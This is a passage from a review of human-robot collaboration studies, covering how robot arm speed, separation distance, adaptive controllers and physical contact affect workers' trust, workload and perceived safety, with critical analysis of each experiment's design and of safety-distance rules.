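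Participants also had little reason to lose trust in the arm. It was small and the pipes were harmless, and one participant asked why the protective equipment was necessary. Only 17 of the 498 runs (3.4%) failed, and none of the failures involved a collision. In most of them, the arm had retreated so far from the person that it reached its joint limits. The experiment is good evidence that people trust a small, slow and reliable arm about equally at three similar speeds, but weak evidence about a large arm, a fast one or one that has just made a mistake.

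### Were these settings the limits in the standard?

Story and colleagues treat 250 mm/s as the highest speed that ISO/TS 15066 allows and 0.182 m as the minimum safe distance at that speed, but neither figure is a general limit.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual gives a maximum speed of 250 mm/s for manual mode, in which a technician programs the robot from within its reach while holding down an enabling switch. When a collaborative arm runs automatically, the permitted speed depends on what the arm might hit, and in the earlier example for the chest it was more than twice as high. It is easy to mistake 250 mm/s for a limit on all collaborative robots, because the reduced-speed clause in the revised ISO 10218 uses the same value. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a post on the Universal Robots user forum, an engineer asks whether that clause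 caps the speed of every collaborative application.

The arm may also have exceeded 250 mm/s in the experiment. That was the limit for straight-line movements, but movements defined by joint angle could be set as fast as 60 degrees per second. A joint turning at that speed moves a tool 0.6 m away at 630 mm/s, unless the controller also caps the tool's speed.

The figure of 0.182 m is harder to defend. With the earlier example values for the separation formula, an arm moving at 250 mm/s needs 0.31 m of separation before any allowances and 0.51 m with them. Even without allowances, 0.182 m would be enough only if the system could detect the person and stop the arm within about a tenth of a second. ISO's definition also requires measuring from every hazardous part of the robot, but Story and colleagues measured only from the tool to the nearest hand or the head. The arm's elbow could therefore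 have been closer to the participant's shoulder than the distance they recorded.

Contact with a light arm at 250 mm/s would usually be within the force limits, so probably no one was in danger. But although Story and colleagues present their speeds as 60%, 80% and 100% of the permitted maximum, they may have tested only the lower part of the range that a real installation could use, and their result may not apply at higher speeds.

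### An arm that slows down looks hesitant

In June 2026, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues in Grenoble tested how a robot arm moves around a person rather than its general speed, in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*. Their controller predicts where the person's hand will go and calculates an imaginary plane between the hand and the arm. It then plans a movement that keeps the arm on its side of the plane and ends with the arm at rest. Within these constraints, the arm can slow down or speed up as it avoids the person, and can start avoiding them from near or far.

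The experiment combined these options in a two-by-two design. Each of the 111 participants (78 women, average age 25) worked with the robot under all four conditions. They rated their workload on the NASA questionnaire and then described the robot on ten four-step scales, such as aggressive to gentle or smooth to rough.

Neither the arm's acceleration (p = 0.353) nor the distance (p = 0.491) had a significant effect on workload, and a weighted version of the workload score gave the same result. The average scores for the four conditions ranged from 2.38 to 2.56, a small spread compared with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

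Participants rated the arm as more hesitant when it slowed down than when it sped up (p < 0.001). It scored about 2.5 and 2.2 respectively on a scale from confident to hesitant, a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. They also rated the slowing arm as weaker (p = 0.001), more fragile (p = 0.029) and rougher (p = 0.037). Distance had no significant effect on any scale, although participants tended to find the arm slightly more polite when it kept farther away (p = 0.080).

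If the arm's behaviour made no difference and the ten scales were independent, at least one scale would still show a "significant" effect at the usual threshold of 0.05 40% of the time. Dividing the threshold by ten, to 0.005, corrects for this, and only the results for hesitancy and weakness pass. The findings on fragility and roughness need repeating before anyone uses them to design a robot.

Speed and separation monitoring usually requires a robot to slow near people, so the behaviour that protects them may also make the arm look hesitant. Starting to slow earlier barely reduced the arm's hesitancy score, which was 2.55 at the short distance and 2.52 at the long one.

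Lopez and colleagues leave to future work whether people trust an arm less when it looks hesitant. Slowing made a significant difference on four of their scales, but not on the one for whether the robot inspired confidence. Workers might even take the slowing as a sign that the arm has noticed them and rely on it more. Speeding up near people would be a poor way to make the arm look confident, because it increases both the separation the arm needs and the force of any contact.

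### Faster robots in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers test speeds that would be hard to justify with a real machine next to a volunteer. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025), at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), projected a workplace onto three walls and the floor of a room for their study, *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*. All 56 participants had worked in manufacturing, warehousing or a stockroom, but only nine had any experience with robots. Each participant moved five blue objects across a virtual table while a virtual arm on the other side moved five red ones, so that their paths crossed.

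The arms were models of three Universal Robots machines with reaches of 0.5, 0.85 and 1.3 m. The team also varied the joints' speed (60, 120 or 180 degrees per second) and number (from five to seven), which made 27 trials per person. Participants rated ten statements about the robot's reliability and predictability from 0 to 100%, and their average rating was the trust score.

Trust averaged 90.5 out of 100 at the lowest speed, 90.3 at the middle one and 89.2 at the highest. The drop at the highest speed was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but was just over one point. With 27 ratings from each person, the experiment could detect differences too small to matter in practice. Fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, so even the fastest arm frightened people very little. The size of the arm did not affect trust, and its speed did not affect how fast people moved their hands or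 how long they took.

In the experiment by Haney and colleagues at NIOSH, workload rose by 9.3 points between the lowest and highest speeds, compared with 2.5 points in the experiment by Story and colleagues at Cranfield and Samlesbury in England. The two numbers are on different scales. Story and colleagues averaged the six parts of the questionnaire, whereas Haney and colleagues appear to have added them, because the differences they report for the six parts add up exactly to the difference in their total. If each part runs to 20, as in the NIOSH team's other experiment, their increase is about 8% of the scale, which is still three times as large as the 2.5% in the English experiment. In both experiments, the increase came largely from people feeling more hurried. Time pressure made up two-thirds of the net increase at NIOSH and three-quarters of it in England, while frustration fell as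 the robot sped up.

The NIOSH team also studied a self-driving cart in a virtual warehouse. *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants walked to a shelf, picked up a box and placed it on the cart. The cart travelled at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s and was between 0.5 and 1.5 m tall. The path to the shelf was straight in half of the 18 trials and curved around the end of a shelving unit in the other half.

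Speed affected trust only on the curved path, where trust was highest at the middle speed. Participants considered the cart less reliable and less consistent when it was very slow or very fast. The shape of the path mattered more than speed. Overall, trust was 1.9 points lower on the curved path than on the straight one, whereas it differed by at most 1.3 points between speeds. At 1.5 m/s, surprise averaged 1.72 out of 6 on the curved path and 1.28 on the straight one. Haney and colleagues think this is because people could see the cart better on a straight path. A warehouse manager might therefore gain more from clearing sightlines than from slowing the cart, although both effects were small.

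These two experiments probably used the same volunteers, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. Both papers describe 56 people, 29 men and 27 women with an average age of 24.8, under the same ethics approval number.

### Speed and mistakes

Time pressure matters more for safety if it leads to errors. In *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Pereira, Arruda and colleagues (2026) at the University of Minho in Portugal asked 25 people to check expiry dates on cans and put them in order on a table for a real Sawyer arm to pick up. (This is a different team from the Pereira and colleagues who built the separation controller described earlier.) The arm moved at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 m/s, and the cans stood at elbow reach or at full arm's length from the participant.

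The highest speed raised workload compared with both lower speeds, but distance alone made no significant difference (p = 0.942). High speed combined with short distance produced the highest workload. People also made more mistakes when the arm moved faster. Forehead sensors measured more brain activity during the task than at rest, but little difference between speeds.

The analysis covers only 21 people because four others had unusable sensor data. It also uses a statistical test meant for separate groups, although every participant worked under all six conditions, so the p values are approximate. Still, this is the clearest sign in these experiments that a faster arm can make people work less accurately. The mistakes were cans in the wrong order. A hurried worker may also be more likely to reach into the arm's path, but nobody measured that.

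In an experiment on the *relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people assembled parts with an ABB YuMi arm running at a low and a high speed. At the high speed, they believed they could work faster and be more productive, but they also reported a higher workload.

### Letting people choose

Fixed settings can miss the speed that people would prefer. In *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) let 48 people in a laboratory kitchen in Munich set a robot arm's speed and stopping distance. The arm, on a ceiling rail, carried an object towards the participant's chest. Participants used one slider for speed, between 44 and 76 cm/s, and another for stopping distance, up to 120 cm. They watched the arm approach and adjusted the sliders until they were comfortable.

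The arm carried nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and in three further rounds its gripper was empty. In an earlier survey, people had rated how dangerous each object seemed in a robot's grip, on a scale from 0 to 100. The sponge scored 7 and the knife 71. The more dangerous the object, the slower and farther away people wanted the arm. Oechsner and colleagues fitted two straight lines, where d is the danger score:

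preferred speed = 73.3 − 0.105 × d (in cm/s)

preferred distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × d (in cm)

The lines give a speed of 73 cm/s and a distance of 16 cm for the sponge, and 66 cm/s and 25 cm for the knife, which the arm presented handle first. The lines fit the objects well, with R² values of 0.83 and 0.77, but they predict individual people less reliably. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 if every participant ranked the danger categories identically, was 0.31 for speed and 0.20 for distance.

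The difference in speed between the sponge and the knife is also small, at 9%. Oechsner and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people notice a change in a robot's speed only when it reaches about 25 to 30%. Many participants set the slider close to its maximum, so they might have preferred higher speeds for harmless objects. Local legal requirements on robot speed set that maximum at 760 mm/s, about three times the supposed ceiling of 250 mm/s.

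People wanted the empty gripper to keep slightly more distance than the harmless objects. Several participants said that the gripper "looks a bit like it's going to choke you". Closing it would be an easy way to improve perceived safety without changing the measured risk much.

These preferences do not show what is safe. With the earlier example values, the separation formula requires about 0.8 m for an arm moving at 66 cm/s, more than three times the distance at which people were happy for the knife to stop. A robot cannot hand over an object from 0.8 m away, so the last stretch has to rely on force and pressure limits, which offer little protection against a blade. An engineer could use people's preferences to make a robot slower or keep it farther away than the physical limits require, but not to relax those limits. The participants also pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the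 object, so nobody had to reach for a knife.

In *Effect of Collaborative Robotic Arm Motion Speed and Human-Robot Distance*, Lei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of three speeds and three distances and asked people how safe they felt. People felt safer when the arm was farther away and when it moved more slowly. Speed mattered most at the medium distance, while distance had more influence at the near and far distances. People reacted most strongly when the arm approached their head and least when it approached their hands.

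### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Robot | Speeds | Who controlled the distance | What was measured | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story and colleagues | Real arm, 0.85 m reach | 0.15–0.25 m/s | Arm kept a minimum, people moved freely | Workload, trust | Workload rose with speed, no significant change in trust |
| Lopez and colleagues | Real arm | Slowing or speeding up near the person | Controller, short or long | Workload, ten impressions of the robot | Slowing arm looked hesitant, workload unchanged |
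| Haney and colleagues, arms | Virtual arms, 0.5–1.3 m reach | 60–180 degrees/s per joint | People chose where to stand | Fear, surprise, trust, workload, hand speed | Trust 1.3 points lower at top speed |
| Haney and colleagues, cart | Virtual cart, 0.5–1.5 m tall | 0.5–1.5 m/s | People, by walking | Fear, surprise, trust, workload, walking | On curved paths, trust highest at 1.0 m/s |
| Pereira, Arruda and colleagues | Real Sawyer arm | 0.3–0.9 m/s | Experimenters, near or far | Workload, errors, brain activity | Workload and errors highest at top speed |
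| Oechsner and colleagues | Real arm on a ceiling rail | 0.44–0.76 m/s | People, with a slider | Preferred speed and distance | Slower and farther for dangerous objects |
| Lei and colleagues | Collaborative arm | Three speeds | Experimenters, three distances | Perceived safety | Fell with speed, rose with distance |

The higher speeds at NIOSH probably explain why trust fell there but not in the experiment by Story and colleagues. The fastest joint speed in that experiment, 60 degrees per second, was the slowest at NIOSH, where trust did not fall significantly until the joints turned at 180 degrees per second, and then only very slightly. Haney and colleagues give the same explanation.

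An older experiment by MacArthur and colleagues, which both teams cite, found a clearer effect. People trusted a mobile robot less when it approached faster or came closer. The participants had no task except to watch the robot approach. In an assembly task, people also see the robot do its job correctly many times, which may affect their trust more than its speed does.

Whether the robot sets the pace seems to affect workload. In the pipe, table and can tasks, a faster arm meant the next part arrived sooner or a partner finished first. In Grenoble, the arm changed speed only while it was avoiding the person, which put less pressure on anyone to hurry. However, Haney and colleagues cite an assembly experiment by Gervasi and colleagues in which speed affected neither workload nor perceived safety, and the differences in design do not obviously explain the conflicting result.

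Distance strongly affected how safe people felt in the experiment by Lei and colleagues, and participants in Munich cared enough about it to adjust it for each object. But it had little or no effect on trust or workload in the other experiments with real robot arms. The results differ partly because perceived safety, trust and workload are different measures, and partly because people who can step back will cancel out much of what the experimenter changes. The task also matters, because at a table the arm mostly comes near people's hands, the part of the body for which Lei and colleagues found the weakest reaction.

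### What short sessions with volunteers cannot show

A trial in the NIOSH arm experiment lasted about 16 seconds, so all 27 trials added up to roughly seven minutes beside the robot. Even in that time people got used to the robot, with trust rising from trial to trial and fear and workload falling. Effects of speed that appear in the first few minutes could fade over a week of work. They could also grow, as the difference in perceived safety between the stopping arm and the monitored arm did over three days in the experiment described earlier.

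The volunteers also compared several speeds within an hour or two. A worker whose robot arm always runs at the same speed cannot make that comparison and may never think about the speed. But that worker has to put up with the arm all day and may have a production target to meet, while a volunteer who dislikes the fast setting knows it will soon be over.

A more serious problem is that participants may not have felt at risk. Story and colleagues use Lee and See's definition of trust, which applies only when people have something to lose. Participants in virtual reality knew that the arm could not touch them, and Haney and colleagues acknowledge that this probably raised the trust and safety ratings. Those ratings may reflect how reliable the robot seemed more than how willing people were to put themselves at risk beside it. Participants in the experiments with real arms faced some risk, but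 could reasonably assume that the researchers had made the robot safe.

None of these experiments tested whether people who trusted the robot more also took more risks, and the experiments were far too small to detect rare mistakes. Suppose overtrust leads a worker to reach into the arm's path once in every 10,000 handovers. Story and colleagues observed at most 1,494 handovers, three in each of 498 runs, so they would have had about a 14% chance of seeing this at least once. A worker who takes one part a minute from a robot reaches 10,000 handovers in about 21 eight-hour shifts.

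## Experiments with robots that adapt to the worker

An adaptive robot measures something about the person beside it and changes its speed, distance or path during the task. Designers hope this will make people more comfortable without reducing output much, or raise output without adding danger. So far the experiments support the second hope better than the first. The clearest gains came from better information about where the person's body was. Slowing the arm when the person seemed stressed reduced output, and in the best-controlled test it did not make people feel safer.

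### From sensor to movement

Every adaptive robot runs a loop. A camera, wristband or chest strap collects data, which software uses to estimate, for example, the position of the person's hand, the part they are reaching for, or their stress. A rule then uses that estimate to set the robot arm's speed, path or distance from the person. The arm moves, the person reacts, and the loop starts again.

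An engineer can check an estimate of hand position against a second measuring system. An estimate of fear based on heart rate is much harder to check, because lifting a box or drinking coffee can also raise heart rate. A camera can update a hand's position many times a second, but one of the systems below averages heartbeats over 30 seconds. A person could walk 48 m in that time, so the heart-rate signal can set the pace of work but is too slow to prevent a collision.

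Mavsar, Simonič and Ude (2025), in *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks*, built a fast control loop for a task from car starter production. A person and a robot arm both place copper rings into a casting model with four slots. A camera tracks the tip of the person's index finger, and a neural network predicts which slot the hand is heading for. If the arm is heading for the same slot or one next to it, the arm switches to the slot farthest away.

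With four slots, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The best network was right 46% of the time after seeing 40% of the movement, 92% after seeing 70%, and almost always by the end, so its predictions became more reliable as the arm had less time left to react.

A separate rule sets the speed. The arm runs at full speed when the hand is at least 30 cm from its tool and stops when the hand is within 5 cm. In between, the speed follows a smooth curve, reaching 6% of full speed at 10 cm and 68% at 20 cm. Because this rule uses the measured distance and ignores the prediction, the arm still slows near the hand when the guess about the slot is wrong.

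Thirty centimetres is a small margin. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers it in 0.15 seconds, enough time for the prediction system to update about twice. The arm yields when pushed, which softens a collision. However, the rule considers only the hand and the tool, not the person's head or the arm's elbow. Mavsar and colleagues also warn that the robot can block the camera's view of the hand. Their evidence for better safety is a demonstration in which the arm slowed and stopped as designed.

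### Different speeds for different parts of the body

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) set a robot arm's speed according to which part of the worker's body was nearest to it. The arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. It moved at up to 1.6 m/s when the person was far away and, when the person came near, slowed to a speed at which contact was acceptable.

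They found those lower speeds by running the arm into a measuring device. For this tool and task, the limits were 50 mm/s for the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s for the hands, arms and chest, and 200 mm/s for the thighs. They then compared four neural networks against a laser scanner, which detects that something has entered an area but not what it is, and against an arm that always ran at the lowest speed.

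| Method | Longest delay measured | Distance a person walks in that time | Time per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network drawing a box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Network tracing the person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Network locating the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Network outlining each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 s |
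| Always at the lowest speed | – | – | 35.1 s |

The network that outlines each body part cut the cycle time by 16% compared with the scanner and by 35% compared with always running slowly. It had the longest delay, so the arm had to slow while the person was still far away, but it located people accurately enough to make up for this. The network that locates joints was much faster but worked less well when something hid part of the body.

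The experiment involved one person, one task and ten repetitions per method, and Bricher and Müller describe it as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. They measured each network's longest delay over five minutes, far too short a period to demonstrate performance level d. In certain postures, the recognition failed to find the person at all. Telling body parts apart also creates a new kind of error. If the network mistook a forehead for a thigh, the robot arm could move at four times the permitted speed, with sixteen times the energy.

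### Slowing down when the heart rate rises

A controller can judge from a person's position how much danger they are in, but not how they feel about it. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether heart rate could indicate how a person feels. The 48 participants were students and employees of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan. Each sat sorting small parts while a lightweight robot arm carried cubes from one side of them to the other.

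Everyone worked for four minutes with each of four controllers, and the team used all 24 possible orders equally often. All four controllers applied speed and separation monitoring and assumed that a person could move at 2 m/s. Two of them kept the arm on a fixed path, where it slowed or stopped if the person was in the way. The other two recalculated the path 20 times a second, so the arm could go around the person. One controller of each type also slowed the arm when the person's heart rate rose:

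speed limit = safe speed × (1 − 0.5 × rise in heart rate ÷ 20)

The rise is measured in beats per minute above the person's own baseline. A rise of 10 beats cuts the limit by a quarter, a rise of 20 halves it, and a rise of 40 stops the arm. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so a faulty wristband could slow the robot needlessly but could not push it past the safe speed.

| Average time to move a cube | Without heart-rate slowing | With heart-rate slowing |
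| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed path | 20.0 s | 22.6 s |
| Recalculated path | 11.8 s | 13.5 s |

Going around the person cut the time per cube by 41%. Tusseyeva and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the person blocking the path for several seconds; for a brief obstruction, waiting is quicker than a detour. Participants also ranked the recalculated path as less safe than the fixed path, on average. In their rankings of the four controllers from safest (1) to least safe (4), the recalculated path averaged 2.77 and the fixed path 2.15 (p = 0.004). The recalculated path was harder to predict, and the arm sometimes moved faster on it.

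Slowing the robot in response to heart rate added 13% to the time per cube on the fixed path and 15% on the recalculated one, and no measure of perceived safety improved. On the fixed path, people felt slightly less relaxed with the slowing (4.08 out of 5 compared with 4.31, p = 0.041) and slightly more nervous (p = 0.049). Both results are only just statistically significant, and the team made many comparisons, so they are better evidence that the slowing didn't help than that it did harm. Tusseyeva and colleagues suspect that the more frequent stops made people nervous. They also point out that the arm was small and already kept its distance, so people probably felt safe without the slowing.

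Practice had a larger effect than any of this. The average rating for feeling relaxed rose from 3.91 in the first four minutes to 4.27 in the next four, whichever controller was running. A short practice session might therefore help a nervous newcomer more than a wristband, and it would not reduce output afterwards.

### Reading attention and stress together

A single signal may be too crude, so Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024), in *PRO-MIND*, combined several. They tested their system on 24 students and researchers in Genoa. In the first experiment, participants sorted and labelled boxes with a robot arm that stamped them. A camera estimated how far each person's head was turned towards the arm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also calculated a score for mental effort, again from 0 to 1, from how often people glanced at the arm, how long they looked at their own task and how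 often they rechecked the instructions. Two distances followed from these scores, in metres:

stopping distance = 0.40 − 0.15 × attention

comfort distance = 0.40 + 0.60 × mental effort

The controller bends the arm's path to keep it outside the comfort distance. If the arm still comes within the stopping distance while moving towards the person, it stops.

With the new system, the task took 221.5 seconds, almost the same as with nobody in the way (220.8 seconds). Two existing methods, which slow the arm near people but keep it on its path, took 283.5 and 236.7 seconds. The new system also kept the arm farther from people than the existing methods did, with an average minimum distance of 0.36 m compared with about 0.30 m.

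However, the team tested the two older methods in simulation, using recordings of people who had worked beside the new system, so those people could not react to the older methods' slower arm. The new system was also the only one that could steer around people. Tusseyeva and colleagues got a large gain from steering alone, so steering, rather than attention or mental effort, may explain much of the improvement here.

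The stopping distance deserves more scrutiny than the comfort distance, because it shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25 m when the person is fully attentive. A person who faces the arm may well react sooner, but may also be thinking about something else. The system measures from the centre of a box drawn around the person. For one of the older methods, Lagomarsino and colleagues added 0.25 m to account for the distance from that centre to the edge. If the same allowance applies here, the stopping zone for a fully attentive person ends roughly at the edge of the box.

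In the second experiment, participants sorted objects for recycling, and the system also adjusted the arm's pace by choosing among 15 versions of each movement, from the smoothest to the fastest. A chest strap measured the average time between heartbeats every 30 seconds, and the system used the camera to detect frantic movements and self-touching, which can be a sign of stress. If the average time between heartbeats fell below the person's resting value and was more than 0.02 seconds shorter than at the last measurement, the arm switched to a smoother, slower version.

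That trigger is very sensitive. For someone with a heart rate of 70, it is a rise of less than two beats per minute, which picking up a box could easily cause. Lagomarsino and colleagues report that the full system limited workload and stress while raising productivity. But the two comparison robots each kept a fixed path and a fixed pace, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the heartbeat rule contributed.

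### Asking people what they prefer

A system can ask people which movements they prefer instead of inferring their comfort from bodily signals. In preference-based optimisation, a person tries two versions of a movement and says which is better, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose what to try next. The person doesn't have to rate their trust numerically. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* applies this method to three settings: how long the movement takes, how far the arm stays from the person, and how close its tool comes to the person's head. A model then learns to predict people's preferences from how they and the robot move, so that the robot could eventually adjust without asking.

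This is a sensible way to choose between settings that are all safe, but using it to maximise trust could lead to overtrust. For example, the optimiser might select slow, smooth arm movements because people prefer them, and people would then trust the robot more even though its camera still misses one hand in a hundred.

People can also prefer an adaptive robot for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, a 2024 study of comfort beside an industrial robot, 15 of 16 participants would rather work with an adaptive robot than with one that kept a constant speed and path, but only three said they trusted it more. Three said the non-adaptive robot was louder and more frightening. Three others said their choice would depend on the performance expected of them, and one of these three explained that the adaptive robot might be too slow.

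### A shorter safety distance for workers who trust the robot

In *Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings*, Freire, Guerrero-Rosado and colleagues (2024) let a worker's trust directly set the safety distance. They designed their system for a plant that recycles electronic waste, where a person and a robot arm take apart microwaves, computer towers, flat screens and emergency lamps. The arm can pick up a screwdriver, two kinds of gripper or a cutting tool.

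A camera reads a code on the worker's helmet, and the system looks up that worker's profile, including how much they have said they trust the robot. In the demonstration, a worker with high trust got a safety distance of 0.70 m and one with low trust got 1.70 m. If the worker comes closer than that, the arm stops and a tablet shows a warning until the worker steps back. The arm also moves faster for workers with high trust. The system changes the speed automatically and does not notify the worker, because the designers assume the change does not interfere with the work. A minimum distance based on the international standards applies even at the highest level of trust.

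There is a reasonable case for adapting the stopping distance to the worker. If the distance were 1.70 m for everyone, a confident worker would stop the arm every time they stepped up to the bench, and might come to see the stops as a nuisance. At 0.70 m, a nervous worker would spend the day uncomfortably close to a moving cutter. The extra metre may keep some nervous workers from avoiding the robot.

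The objection is that trust is not evidence of safety. The worker who reports the most trust may be well informed, or may have stopped watching the arm. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers the extra metre in about 0.6 seconds, so an overtrusting worker loses that time, in which a slow sensor could catch up or a colleague could shout. If 0.70 m is enough for the arm to stop in time, the loss matters only when something else has gone wrong, such as a blocked camera or worn brakes, but an inattentive worker is the least likely to notice such a fault.

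Raising the speed at the same time makes this worse. With the example values used earlier for the separation formula, 0.70 m is enough for an arm moving at about 0.5 m/s, but at 1 m/s it needs 1.09 m. A minimum distance therefore protects people only if the controller recalculates it whenever the speed changes.

The system first measures trust through questionnaires that workers fill in before they use it. Their trust may change afterwards, for example if they see the arm drop a screen or grow careless over the week. Workers with a production target would also have a reason to report more trust than they feel, once they notice that this gets them a faster arm and fewer stops.

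Freire and colleagues tested whether the parts of their system worked together. In their pilot studies, the system recognised different workers, changed the safety distance and stopped the arm when somebody crossed the safety boundary. They assessed this qualitatively and left performance figures and formal measures of workload and user experience to future work. The pilots show that a robot can adjust its safety distance to reported trust, but they provide no evidence that doing so reduces stops, improves comfort or keeps workers equally safe.

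### Adding distance without taking any away

Part of this conflict has a simple solution. The controller calculates the protective separation distance for the arm's current speed, looks up the distance the worker prefers, and uses the larger of the two:

distance = max(protective distance, preferred distance)

When the arm moves at 1 m/s, the protective distance is 1.09 m, so the robot keeps that distance even from a confident worker who would be happy at 0.70 m. A worker who prefers 1.70 m gets the full 1.70 m. The confident worker can come closer if the arm slows down, because the protective distance falls to 0.70 m at about 0.5 m/s. The recycling system does the opposite, shortening the distance and raising the speed together when trust is high.

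The rule also limits the damage a bad estimate can do. If the system wrongly concludes that a worker trusts the robot completely, the worker still gets the full protective distance, and mistaking a calm worker for a terrified one only wastes time. The software that estimates trust therefore doesn't need to be as reliable as a safety function, as long as it cannot interfere with the controller that calculates the protective distance. The heart-rate controllers in Kazakhstan apply the same principle to speed, since they can only lower a limit that is already safe.

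The time lost depends on how long the worker spends between 1.09 and 1.70 m from the arm. Suppose the arm takes 20 seconds per part and stops whenever the worker is too close, and the worker spends 2 seconds of each cycle in that range.

| Preferred distance | Distance under the rule | Time per part | Parts per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 m | 1.09 m | 20 s | 180 |
| 1.70 m | 1.70 m | 22 s | 164 |

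Keeping extra distance from a nervous worker reduces output by 9%. With 4 seconds in that zone instead of 2, the reduction would be 17%. The measured reduction from slowing the robot in response to heart rate falls in the same range. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, this slowing would reduce the fixed-path arm's output from about 1,440 cubes to 1,270, and the other arm's from about 2,450 to 2,130.

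A factory would want to know that workers benefit from the extra distance, and the heart-rate experiment found no benefit on average. The extra distance is easier to justify for people who ask for it than as an automatic response to a signal they may not know they are giving. The rule also gives overtrusting workers only the protective distance. To help them, a designer could start from that distance and lengthen it when the worker looks away. The Genoa system also lengthens the distance when the worker looks away, but it shortens it for workers who look attentive.

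### When the robot scores the person

Rahman (2025), in *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, had a robot calculate its "trust" in the person. He first asked 32 people to hand a screwdriver to a small robot arm and measured how they moved. When they had little trust in the robot, they moved their hands more slowly, gripped the screwdriver harder and held their hand at an angle to the arm, as if bracing for a bump. They did much the same the first time they worked with it.

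Rahman then programmed the arm to imitate this caution when it handed a screwdriver to a person during the assembly of a car's centre console. The arm's trust is a score between 0 and 1:

score = a × performance now + b × performance before + c × faults now + d × faults before + noise

Performance and faults are ratings of the person's work, and the weights a to d come from practice trials. When the score is high, the arm hands over the screwdriver at 70% of its maximum speed. When the score is medium, it slows to 60% and turns its gripper partly to the side, and when the score is low, it slows to 40% and turns the gripper further. Both changes are meant to reduce the force on the person's hand in a collision.

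The same 32 people worked with this adaptive arm and with one that always used the fastest handover. With the adaptive one, their workload was 43% lower and their trust in the robot was 28% higher. Handover safety, based on the share of handovers in which the person felt no impact, improved by 30%. Handovers were about 1% less efficient, but the assembly overall was 8% more efficient.

These effects are large for a small change in behaviour. The adaptive arm used the ordinary fast handover in 80% of trials, the medium one in 15% and the slowest in 5%, so in most trials it moved the same way as the comparison arm. Rahman suggests that seeing the trust score on a screen made people work more carefully. But the screen showed the score in both conditions, so it does not readily explain the difference between them.

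The score has little in common with human trust beyond the name. A person who trusts a robot accepts the possibility of getting hurt, but the arm faces no such risk. Rahman calls the calculated values "artificial trust". The score is a running estimate of how well the worker has been performing, and the arm uses it to predict whether they are ready to take the screwdriver. This use is cautious, because a low score makes the arm gentler and a high score only leaves it at its normal speed. But good work doesn't guarantee readiness, since a worker who has assembled every part correctly can still be looking away when the screwdriver arrives.

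## Experiments on contact, robot errors and misplaced trust

The robots in the speed and distance experiments mostly did their jobs and kept clear of people. A worker may learn more about a robot when it touches them, startles them or makes a mistake, and trust changed much more in experiments on such events. A failed delivery or a few encouraging sentences changed it by 15 to 20 points out of 100, whereas tripling the speed of a virtual arm's joints had lowered it by little more than one point. But trust often changed even though the robot's reliability stayed the same, and few of these experiments recorded anything that could injure a person.

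### Being touched by a robot

Very few studies link contact force to trust. The research behind the force limits measures when contact begins to hurt. Han, Park and colleagues (2024) did this for impacts in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes impact and pinching tests on 112 people. To test how contact within those limits affects trust, researchers would have to bump volunteers with a robot arm at, say, 50, 100 and 140 N and then record how willingly they kept working beside it. The closest experiments used much gentler contact.

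In *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (2025), a robot arm with a soft gripper swept a towel three times along the arms of 106 people aged 18 to 89, who rated their trust in robots before and after. The participants were visitors to the launch of a robotics centre at Stanford. The team used the soft gripper on all of them and compared its forces with those of a rigid gripper only on a mannequin, so the study cannot show whether any change in trust came from gentle contact or simply from meeting a robot.

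*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measured force and trust. At a hospital in Heidelberg, 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88 walked beside a humanoid robot on a mobile base, along a 10 m path and back. An experimenter steered the robot from about 2 m behind and kept it below 0.5 m/s, less than half the participants' usual walking speed. Each participant tried four kinds of contact and rated each walk from 1 to 5.

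| Contact | Median force | Trust | Felt safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 N | 4.29 | 4.83 |
| Hand on the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 4.75 | 4.96 |
| Linked arms | 5.9 N | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Forearm resting on the robot's forearm | 14.3 N | 4.46 | 4.96 |

The team estimated force from the torque in the robot's joints. The estimate was 1.2 N when there was no contact, which roughly indicates the size of the error.

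The lightest touch, linked arms, got the lowest trust ratings, and the two firmer kinds of contact scored higher than no contact at all, so trust did not fall as force rose. Participants described linking arms as uncomfortable and too rigid. Many were unsure where to put their arm and only pretended to touch the robot. Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

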